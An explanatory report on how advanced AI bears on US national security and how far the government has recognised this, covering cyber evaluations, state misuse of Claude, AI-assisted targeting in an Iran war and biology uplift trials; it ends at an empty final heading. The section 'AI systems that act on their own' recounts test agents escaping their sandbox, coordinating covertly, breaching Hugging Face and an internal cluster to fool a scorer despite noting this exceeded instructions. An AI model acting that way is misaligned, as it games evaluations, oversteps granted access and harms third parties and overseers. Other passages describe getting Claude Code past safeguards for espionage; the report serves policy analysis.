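# The national security implications of advanced AI, and how far the US government has recognised them

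## What is meant by advanced AI, and what would count as government recognition

Advanced AI is a loose term for the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day and the even more capable ones that several companies have said they mean to build. Such systems can write software, find flaws in it and answer expert questions in science, which makes them useful to businesses but also to armies, intelligence services and terrorist groups. The United States government does not build the leading systems. Analysts and officials disagree about how well it has grasped what these systems could mean for national security, partly because people use the same terms for different systems and because "the government takes AI seriously" can describe anything from a speech to a law.

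### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A chess program, by contrast, is narrow AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology advances, so anyone writing a rule for them has to decide which models it covers and update that definition often.

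Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's outputs improve. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it again. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Other companies keep their weights secret, and for them theft of the weights would be the most serious loss.

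Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. In common use it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The oldest definition in *AGI*, a short survey by METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, comes from a 1997 paper on international security. In that paper, Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain and could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels instead of a single threshold, from "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). On that scale, ChatGPT already counted as emerging AGI. Other definitions use economic results, such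 as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10 per cent.

American official usage is no more settled. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), Senator Mike Rounds's bill for a Pentagon committee on AGI, requires only "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". A system that equalled an ordinary office worker at most mental work could meet Rounds's definition but fall far short of the Commission's, which is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

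Congress passed a version of the Rounds proposal in December 2025, without the definition. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence act, uses the term AGI four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". Kraus (2026) also notes this gap in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Officials required to assess an adversary's pursuit of AGI must therefore decide for themselves what counts as achieving it.

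Some analysts would rather drop the term AGI. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defends the White House for leaving AGI out of its July 2025 AI Action Plan, on the ground that the term is arbitrary and of little use to policy. Participants in a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), among them Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, agreed that the concept is contested but still saw serious security risks. They thought these risks would grow as general-purpose systems became more capable and autonomous, with no single milestone to mark the change. Their view seems the fairer basis for reading official documents, and on that basis an agency that prepares for AI able to do most expert mental work has prepared for AGI, even if it uses another term.

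Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. The capitalised "Super Intelligence" in federal documents just means AI, because the order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) substitutes it for "Artificial Intelligence". *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, defines AGI as AI at roughly human level and superintelligence as AI that might be more capable than all of humanity combined.

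Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design and train their successors, could carry the technology quickly from AGI to superintelligence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described how this might happen in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024). Training a model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and afterwards the developer can run many copies of it in parallel. If the model is as good at AI research as the best few people in a laboratory, he argued, the company gains the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of AI workers, who help to build the next model. Some experts whom he cites expect the passage from AGI to superintelligence to take between a few months and a few years, though he grants that nobody can guarantee it will happen at all. The argument also assumes that extra researchers make progress faster,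 but researchers of any kind need computing time to test their ideas. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that, up to 2030, progress could slow for want of data or energy, keep its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

### Why the question arises

The US government paid for the first nuclear weapons and owned them. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants under Army contracts for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that made the bomb. After the war, Congress kept the weapons and the material for them under federal control. Officials did not depend on private firms for information about what the weapons could do or any plans to sell them.

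Private investors pay for frontier AI, companies own the weights, and their executives decide when to release a model and to whom. Bengio described frontier development as "fully in private hands". Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that one of the challenges is that "it's not being developed by government". He asked the senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers in the top 1 per cent. The government would then learn of a large change in the balance between cyber attack and defence from the company that had caused it.

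The US government buys aircraft and satellites from private firms, so private ownership of AI models does not by itself prove that it is unprepared. But the government usually writes the specification for those aircraft and satellites and is the main customer, whereas AI companies design their models for a world market. Officials who want to know what a frontier model can do need the developer's consent, a contract or a legal power.

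Several federal bodies share the work of finding out and responding:

- The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) runs the armed forces and buys what they use.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks; its AI Security Center has the task, Kraus reports, of writing guidance on guarding advanced AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.
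- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and the present director, Jay Clayton, also leads the president's new Super Intelligence Force, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
- The Energy Department looks after the design and upkeep of nuclear warheads and owns the national laboratories, whose supercomputers it is to join into a single platform for AI-driven science under the Genesis Mission, the programme in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025).
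- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models.
- The armed services committees of the House and the Senate draft the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law on Pentagon policy and spending, through which Congress has passed most of its AI legislation since late 2022.
- The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission studies what economic ties with China mean for American security and sends Congress recommendations, which nobody has to follow.

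### Five tests of recognition

A public body can know about a danger and do nothing. What outsiders can check is how far it has acted, and five kinds of action leave a public trace:

1. The body says in an official document that advanced AI matters for national security.
2. It makes a particular person or office responsible.
3. It spends money on the matter and gains access to the systems themselves.
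4. It plans for the arrival of AGI.
5. It uses binding powers, or asks for them.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, counts as an official statement. In it President Trump wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations that require coordinated action". Testimony from an outside expert would not count, even before a Senate subcommittee, because Mitre, for example, spoke for RAND and not for the Senate. Statements are also the easiest kind of recognition to give, since an administration can issue one without changing anything else.

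Making specific officials responsible for advanced AI takes a little more commitment, and it counts as recognition. Section 1535 of the defence act, for example, makes the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs of an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, requires the committee to meet at least once every three months, and sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for a report. Because the section names officials and sets dates, Congress and the press can check whether the work was done. The section shows recognition by Congress, and the Pentagon should get credit only when the committee meets and reports.

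Full recognition requires both money and access, because the government needs staff to examine models as well as models for them to test. It would meet this standard if it funded a team of testers and had an agreement letting them run a new model before anyone outside the company uses it. Executive Order 14409 partly meets this standard. It provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a benchmark of their cyber capabilities. But participation is voluntary, and the order comes with no new money; Trump told the budget office to look for existing grant programmes with funds to spare for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

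Planning for AGI requires more than concern about today's models. An amendment that a member proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" at the Pentagon to study and prepare for the security implications of AGI. To count as planning, such an initiative would have to produce a usable plan, one that says what event triggers it, who decides, and what happens next. Mitre suggested contingencies to plan for, among them a loss of control over an AI system and a technological surprise that puts China ahead. Canada's government has tried a small version of the exercise. In March 2025 its Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, and a think tank ran a one-day workshop for about 30 officials, researchers and company staff. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the five scenarios for 2030 that the participants worked through, which ranged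 from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. A day's discussion is far from a plan, but the participants did ask what governments should do if AGI or superintelligence came within five years.

Binding powers are those that someone must obey. An order to an AI company under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production and put defence orders first, would clearly meet this test. The Treasury's existing rules on investment abroad also meet it, but they bind American investors. Aimed chiefly at China, they prohibit certain investments in AI systems trained with more than set amounts of computing, or require Americans to report them. In December 2025, according to Kraus, Congress gave the Treasury clear authority to modify these rules. Executive Order 14409 fails the test by design, because one clause bars reading its section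 on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models before release.

That clause shows that the tests measure action, not good judgement. Trump opened the same order by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, so the missing power reflects a deliberate choice. The tests also have to take account of what each body can do. The US-China Commission should not be marked down for failing to regulate, because it has no authority to do so. A president or a congressional committee has less excuse for inaction.

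### Where the tests can mislead

Much of the relevant work is secret. The NSA's benchmark for frontier models is classified, so the public cannot know how capable a model must be before the agency treats it as a security matter. The Pentagon's steering committee must publish the unclassified part of its report, but it may put its most revealing conclusions in a classified annex. Public silence is therefore weak evidence that an agency has done nothing, especially for the NSA, which could run a large programme on AGI without disclosing it. A long silence from Congress is stronger evidence of inaction, because Congress passes most of its laws and holds many of its hearings in the open. For both, a published order or budget is firm evidence of action.

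The opposite error is to count every use of AI as recognition. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff generative AI from companies such as Google and xAI, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth later released a strategy for an "AI-first" force. In the December defence act, as Kraus recounts, Congress called for AI in vehicle maintenance, logistics and financial auditing. These steps show that officials find current models useful. But an office can use a chatbot to draft memos without considering what would happen if a rival state or an American company had a system that could replace most of the office's analysts.

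Adoption is still some evidence of recognition. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study of competition between the United States and China, argues that a state with AGI would have to apply it before gaining any power, and that a military that had never used AI would probably be slow to do so. Mitre also wanted operators to experiment with the technology. Use of AI is relevant to the access test when officials run frontier models to find out what the models can do. Routine office use is almost no evidence that anyone has planned for AGI.

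## How advanced AI could add to military and intelligence power

Most of the ways in which advanced AI could change the balance between states fit a list that Mitre gave the Senate subcommittee in 2025. RAND's work on AGI, he testified, had revealed five hard national security problems:

- A "wonder weapon" could appear suddenly and give its first owner a decisive advantage. His example was a cyber capability so good at exploiting an enemy's defences that, in the fuller wording of Mitre's written testimony, the first strike "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".
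- National power could shift as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. Finding might become easier than hiding, large numbers of weapons might beat precise ones, and command might work better from the centre or from the edges.
- An AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" that takes non-experts through the steps of making weapons of mass destruction.
- AI systems could act with enough independence to count as actors on the world stage.
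- The race for AGI could make relations between states unstable and set off the conflict that each side hoped to deter.

The million expert programmers in Mitre's example could contribute to nearly all five. A cyber command could use them to break into an enemy's networks, a weapons laboratory to write simulation software, and an AI company to develop its next model. But their code has no military effect until somebody else supplies the targets, access, materials or orders it needs, and a lack of any of these can stop AI from adding to a country's power.

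The evidence is stronger for some of the ways advanced AI could add to military and intelligence power than for others. Armed forces, spies and security agencies used frontier models in real operations in 2025 and 2026. This shows that they found the models worth using, but seldom shows how much difference the models made. Controlled tests measure the models' abilities more precisely, but usually without an enemy who fights back. Some of the gravest possibilities are supported only by argument.

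### Cyber attack and defence

To take over a network, an intruder has to map it, find a flaw, write code that exploits the flaw, and then move from machine to machine until he controls the ones that matter. Few people can do all of this well. A frontier model supplies the skill as software, so a cyber command with one can run as many operations at once as its computers allow. In peacetime it could steal more secrets, and in war it could try to cut an enemy's communications or electricity.

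The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how far models get along this path unaided. It built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

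The scores soon rose. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which centres on the equipment that controls industrial machinery. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

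Nobody was defending either network. AISI gave the models initial access, left out much of the security software that real companies run, and did not penalise the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. The tests do not show whether it could attack a military headquarters whose staff monitor the network around the clock. AISI is still building tests with active defences.

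AISI's shorter tasks show how fast this ability is growing. For each model, AISI estimates the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of every eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved almost all of them, so AISI can no longer say how far their ability extends.

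OpenAI made a stronger claim in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber capability, which is above High in its safety framework. OpenAI had first treated a newly launched model as High only that February. The company rated its own model using its own standard, so the rating carries less weight than an outside test, but it is consistent with AISI's results.

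Spies are already using AI in cyber operations. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its systems and traced it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, with what it called high confidence. The group had manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into trying to infiltrate about 30 targets around the world, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a framework in which the model carried out the operation while people supervised. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They included a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign, and Anthropic found that the people behind such attacks often supervised the work rather than doing it themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts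 Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Both cases rely on Anthropic's own account of who the attackers were and how much the model did for them.

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws in their own software and fix them first. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, but they still have to fix the flaws they find. The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral* reports that one Iran-linked account used Claude to catalogue known security flaws in maritime satellite terminals and industrial control products. Such a list is useful to an attacker only where owners have been slow to install the fixes. Defenders who can update their systems in hours may benefit more than attackers, but a navy that has to wait until a ship is in port probably will not.

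Frontier models have proved useful for cyber attack both in tests and in real espionage. Mitre's first strike would be harder, because the attacker would have to disable every means of retaliation. That would require knowing where all of them are, reaching those not connected to the internet, and making the whole attack work at the same moment without rehearsing on the real targets. A million good programmers would help with the last two tasks, but nobody has shown that they would be enough, and the enemy might have as many working on its defence.

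### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more calls, messages and images than their staff can review. A model can translate and summarise this material, match names across it and write the software that stores it, work that otherwise requires linguists, analysts and programmers. An agency that uses models well can find a person or military unit sooner, or watch many more of them. A model cannot read messages that remain encrypted. It may also misread or invent information, and its answers will be out of date if the records it uses are.

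The best-documented cases involve governments watching their own people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a single consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to build a system for collecting mobile-phone data. Anthropic also banned 16 accounts run by two units that it tied to Iran's paramilitary security agencies. One unit, in the city of Qom, used the model in place of an engineering department and built, among other things, a browser add-on that posed as a prayer-times tool and harvested identities from social networks. The other had Claude analyse 155,216 social media posts and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, though it may have inflated the figure to impress its superiors. The Siasat Daily adds that Claude refused direct requests to profile people,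 but Anthropic conceded that its safeguards let through many requests for help with the surveillance software itself.

Iran also used Claude against the United States. *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* (Ceder, 2026) describes "targeting handbooks" that an Iranian user compiled from open sources: names of service members from public military photographs, identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast, and scripts for searching commercial satellite images. Large intelligence services have staff for such work, so the gain is probably greatest for states without such staff. Iran struck American naval targets in the Gulf during the 2026 war, but Anthropic did not say whether anything made with Claude contributed to the strikes.

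On the American side, The Soufan Center (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Claude helped assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. The officials who spoke to the press did not say how good the assessments were. The NSA, which would have the most to gain from AI that reads intercepts, publishes almost nothing about how it handles them. The use of AI for intelligence work is therefore well documented, but almost nothing is known about its results.

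### Targeting, command and autonomous forces

The Iran war has produced the fullest public record of frontier AI in combat. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 after a month. Commanders chose targets with the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence.

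Palantir had built Claude into the platform. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the combined system proposed hundreds of targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. One source told the Post that planning that used to take weeks now happened in near-real time. The Guardian reported that the system also recommended which weapon to use, taking stocks into account, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. In Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a senior Pentagon official asserts that the strikes also used Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The evidence that Claude was used in the January raid that captured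 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, is weaker. The claim comes from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to its *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026).

In this route, AI replaces the hours that staff officers spend turning intelligence into a list of targets. It is hard to tell how many of those hours a frontier model saved, because Maven also does a great deal without Claude and none of these accounts gives the number of targets that the same staff would have found with the older tools. The results of the faster planning are easier to judge. It led to strikes, but the strikes did not bring the political result they were meant to. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American forces in the region, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets. In late November,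 nearly nine months into the war, Iran was still striking American forces and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

It can also fail earlier, when the target is chosen. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so it is unknown how much the software contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies current practice can speed up the error. The Decoder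 reports that Paul Scharre of CNAS wants people to check a model's output when lives are at stake. Such checks use up some of the time that the system is mainly meant to save.

People still reviewed the targets in Iran, if only briefly. In a force that could fight without such review, AI would replace the pilot or operator. An army could then send out many more drones than it has people to fly them, and the drones would not need a radio link that an enemy can jam. Mitre's questions about hiding and finding, or mass and precision, would then have practical consequences. If large numbers of cheap machines could search a whole region, for example, mobile missile launchers that now survive by moving might no longer be safe, and their owner could no longer count on them to deter an attack.

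There are several obstacles to using advanced AI in autonomous weapons. The largest models run in data centres, and a small drone can carry only a much smaller one. Factories have to build the drones, and commanders have to trust a machine to tell a soldier from a farmer. The Pentagon is paying for autonomous weapons, but the accounts of the Iran war by O'Connor and the Post describe no frontier model that picked a target and struck it without human approval, so the case for frontier models in this role still rests on argument. Ceder recounts that Anthropic lost its place in government after it refused Pentagon terms that it believed would have opened the way to fully autonomous weapons.

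### Weapons research

The malicious mentor is the most frightening of Mitre's examples because it would give a handful of people a power that only states have had until now. Anyone can look up biology, but the practical skill is scarce, and students normally learn it from a supervisor in the lab. A patient, expert chatbot could take the supervisor's place.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this idea in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, from around Boston and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants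 worked without instruction on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the others, just short of the usual standard of significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

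The result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of participants to succeed without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. So few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also used models from mid-2025, which have since been replaced by more capable ones. However, the trial was easier for amateurs than a real attempt would be, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which a real plotter would have to obtain without drawing attention.

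Models of the same generation helped far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with several frontier models and up to 13 hours outscored experts on several biology tests. Yet the models often scored higher alone than when a novice used them, so novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Errors by the models can contribute to this. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, which a beginner may not know enough to notice. Both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps.

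A trained scientist would catch many of those mistakes, and Hong and colleagues suggest this is why AI has looked more useful in studies of experienced researchers. If they are right, a state weapons programme has more to gain from today's models than a terrorist cell does. The models would supply designs, calculations and software, saving the programme's engineers some time. The programme would still need test ranges, special materials and factories, which often take longer to obtain than the design.

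There is little public evidence about the use of AI in weapons programmes. Anthropic caught a group in Yemen using Claude to develop targeting software for guided missiles, but it is not known whether the software ever guided one. The one large laboratory trial with amateurs found that AI models gave them little help, though those models are now out of date. The evidence on state programmes is limited to people caught trying to use AI, and any conclusion beyond that is inference.

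### AI systems that act on their own

An AI able to "break out of the box" was a thought experiment when Mitre testified in March 2025, but something close to it happened sixteen months later. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that work through a long task by themselves, could exploit software flaws. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have and intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got round both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others.

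Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve honestly, and they seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

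OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), fits that explanation. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. Between 13 and 19 July they also gained full administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. Some noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was probably outside their instructions, but carried on. Their efforts gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

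The people in charge were slow to understand what was happening. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

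The outside investigators acknowledge limits to their work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators admit that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their choices about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

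No government was involved in the attack, and no person ordered it. That makes the case more useful to a military reader, because its causes were ordinary: persistent software, an impossible task and a score to win. An armed force might want that persistence in a cyber weapon that has to keep working after it loses contact with its operators, but it could not be sure that the weapon would stay inside the enemy's network. OpenAI's one remaining safeguard was that the agents were running on its own computers, and it began to shut them down once it saw what they were doing. A weapon running on machines in another country would be harder to shut down.

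Of Mitre's five problems, this one has the most direct evidence, because the incident took place on real companies' systems and both OpenAI and outsiders examined it afterwards. However, it happened in a test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that some agents drifted from their own tasks and began to gather access and credentials for the group, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted only days. An AI that pursues its own aims over months, as an independent actor in world affairs would have to, is still a matter of argument.

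### Automated AI research

If AI could improve itself, it would add more to military and intelligence power in all the ways described so far. The hundreds of thousands of AI workers that Bengio imagined would replace the scarcest people in the industry. The military effect would be indirect. Whoever had such a system would get better tools for hacking, analysis and weapons design sooner than its rivals, and might extend its lead with each new model.

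Many steps lie between AI research and greater military or intelligence power, and limited computing time for experiments is only the best-known obstacle. Someone also has to choose which problems are worth the effort and notice when a result is wrong. The improved model then has to reach a cyber command or a laboratory that knows how to use it.

Tests show that AI has some of the skills needed for AI research. AISI calculates from METR's figures that the length of the software tasks that frontier models complete 80 per cent of the time has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Writing software is a large part of AI research, but a model can write software well and still have poor judgement about what to try next.

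The Hugging Face incident is also relevant evidence, because the agents in effect set up a research organisation. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on, and Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. The agents also duplicated one another's work, got in one another's way, and tried for days to defeat a check that did not exist. The incident shows that large numbers of AI workers can divide up a technical problem without a human manager. It is less certain that they would make faster progress on questions that nobody has yet answered, and the claim that this would add to military power so far rests only on argument.

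### Instability between states

The last of Mitre's problems could arrive before AGI does, because governments act on what they think a rival is about to have. If leaders in Beijing believed, even mistakenly, that the United States was months away from a cyber weapon that could disarm them, they would have reason to sabotage American data centres, steal the model weights or strike first. The thin evidence for such a weapon is therefore little reassurance. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers written with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines whether this ambiguous period before AGI holds the greatest risks.

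No war or near-war has yet started in this way, and the case for expecting one rests on an analogy with the nuclear arms race. But one of the conditions for it, an AI attack of unknown origin, has already occurred. For several days in July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. If the AI had strayed into a Chinese military network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether Washington had sent it, and even OpenAI could not have told them until 20 July.

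Mitre has also warned that progress on one of the five problems may make others worse, and instability seems the one most likely to worsen. A government that rushes frontier models into its cyber command, to avoid being surprised by a rival's wonder weapon, gives its rivals a reason to rush too. If it keeps its best models secret to stop amateurs from misusing them, its rivals have to guess what the models can do, and nervous military planners will probably overestimate them.

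## Whether being first would give a lasting advantage

Governments that rush their AI programmes usually believe that coming second means losing. If a lead of a few months could decide a war, almost any expense to keep it would be justified. But if a rival could develop the same capabilities six months later and lose little by the delay, the Pentagon would do better to spend the money on getting ordinary units to use existing models.

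### The argument for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in a series of essays in 2024. In the one on government, Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he wrote that once superintelligence exists, a lead of months could be "potentially decisive in military conflict". He reaches that conclusion by four premises:

1. An AI as good as human researchers can take over the work of AI research.
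2. It builds a better researcher, which builds a better one still, so progress compounds. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.
3. Whoever starts this process first pulls away, and a lead of a few months becomes a very large gap in capability.
4. The gap in capability becomes military superiority, because the leader's AI invents weapons and ways into networks that the rival cannot answer.

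The fourth premise needs the most explaining, since armies normally take decades to replace their equipment. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and probably make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If "a few years" means four, each month of lead equals about two years of ordinary weapons development, and a six-month lead equals more than twelve years. One of his examples is a swarm of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces before that country used them.

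He also wants a lead for a reason that does not depend on winning a war. A developer that is well ahead can use some of its lead to improve safety, for instance by delaying the next training run for three months to check a worrying test result. A developer with a rival close behind may not dare to wait. A lead is valuable for this purpose even if the fourth premise is false.

### What a lead of months is worth

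If a measure of capability doubles every D months, a developer who is L months ahead of another will score 2^(L/D) times as high. The length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every 4 months, by recent estimates. At that rate, a 4-month lead gives a ratio of 2, a 6-month lead gives 2.8, and a 12-month lead gives 8.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, D, and estimates of D have fallen. METR's earlier estimate was seven months, equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the figures that METR published in January 2026, puts the newer rate at tenfold growth a year, or a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table also includes a doubling time of two months, which is what a four-month doubling time would become if AI made research twice as fast.

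| Doubling time (D) | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 8 | 64 |

A single speed-up in research widens the gap only until the rival speeds up too, so the bottom row may be a weaker argument for hurrying than it looks. Suppose that research goes twice as fast once a developer reaches a certain level, and that a rival is six months behind. In the six months the rival takes to reach that level at the old pace, the leader makes three doublings, and the ratio rises from 2.8 to 8. The rival then speeds up as well, so the ratio stays at 8 and the lead stays at six months. For the gap to keep widening, either the pace has to keep increasing, as the second premise claims, or the rival has to take longer to make the same progress, perhaps because it has fewer chips.

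The ratio is also a poor measure of military power. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is no better at tasks both models can finish, which may include much staff work. The formula omits how many copies each side can run, which depends on chips and electricity, and whether anyone in the armed forces uses the model. The choice of measure also affects how large the lead seems. On an index that rises by a steady number of points a year, the same lead is a fixed difference in points, which sounds much less dramatic than "eight times".

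A spy who copies the leader's model weights immediately reduces the lead, L, to zero for that model, whatever D is. Aschenbrenner accepts this and thinks that if things continued as they were going in 2024, China could steal both the weights and the discoveries behind them. The thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model at scale. But if the model is good at AI research, the thief also gains the tool the leader would have used to get ahead again.

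### How far ahead the United States is

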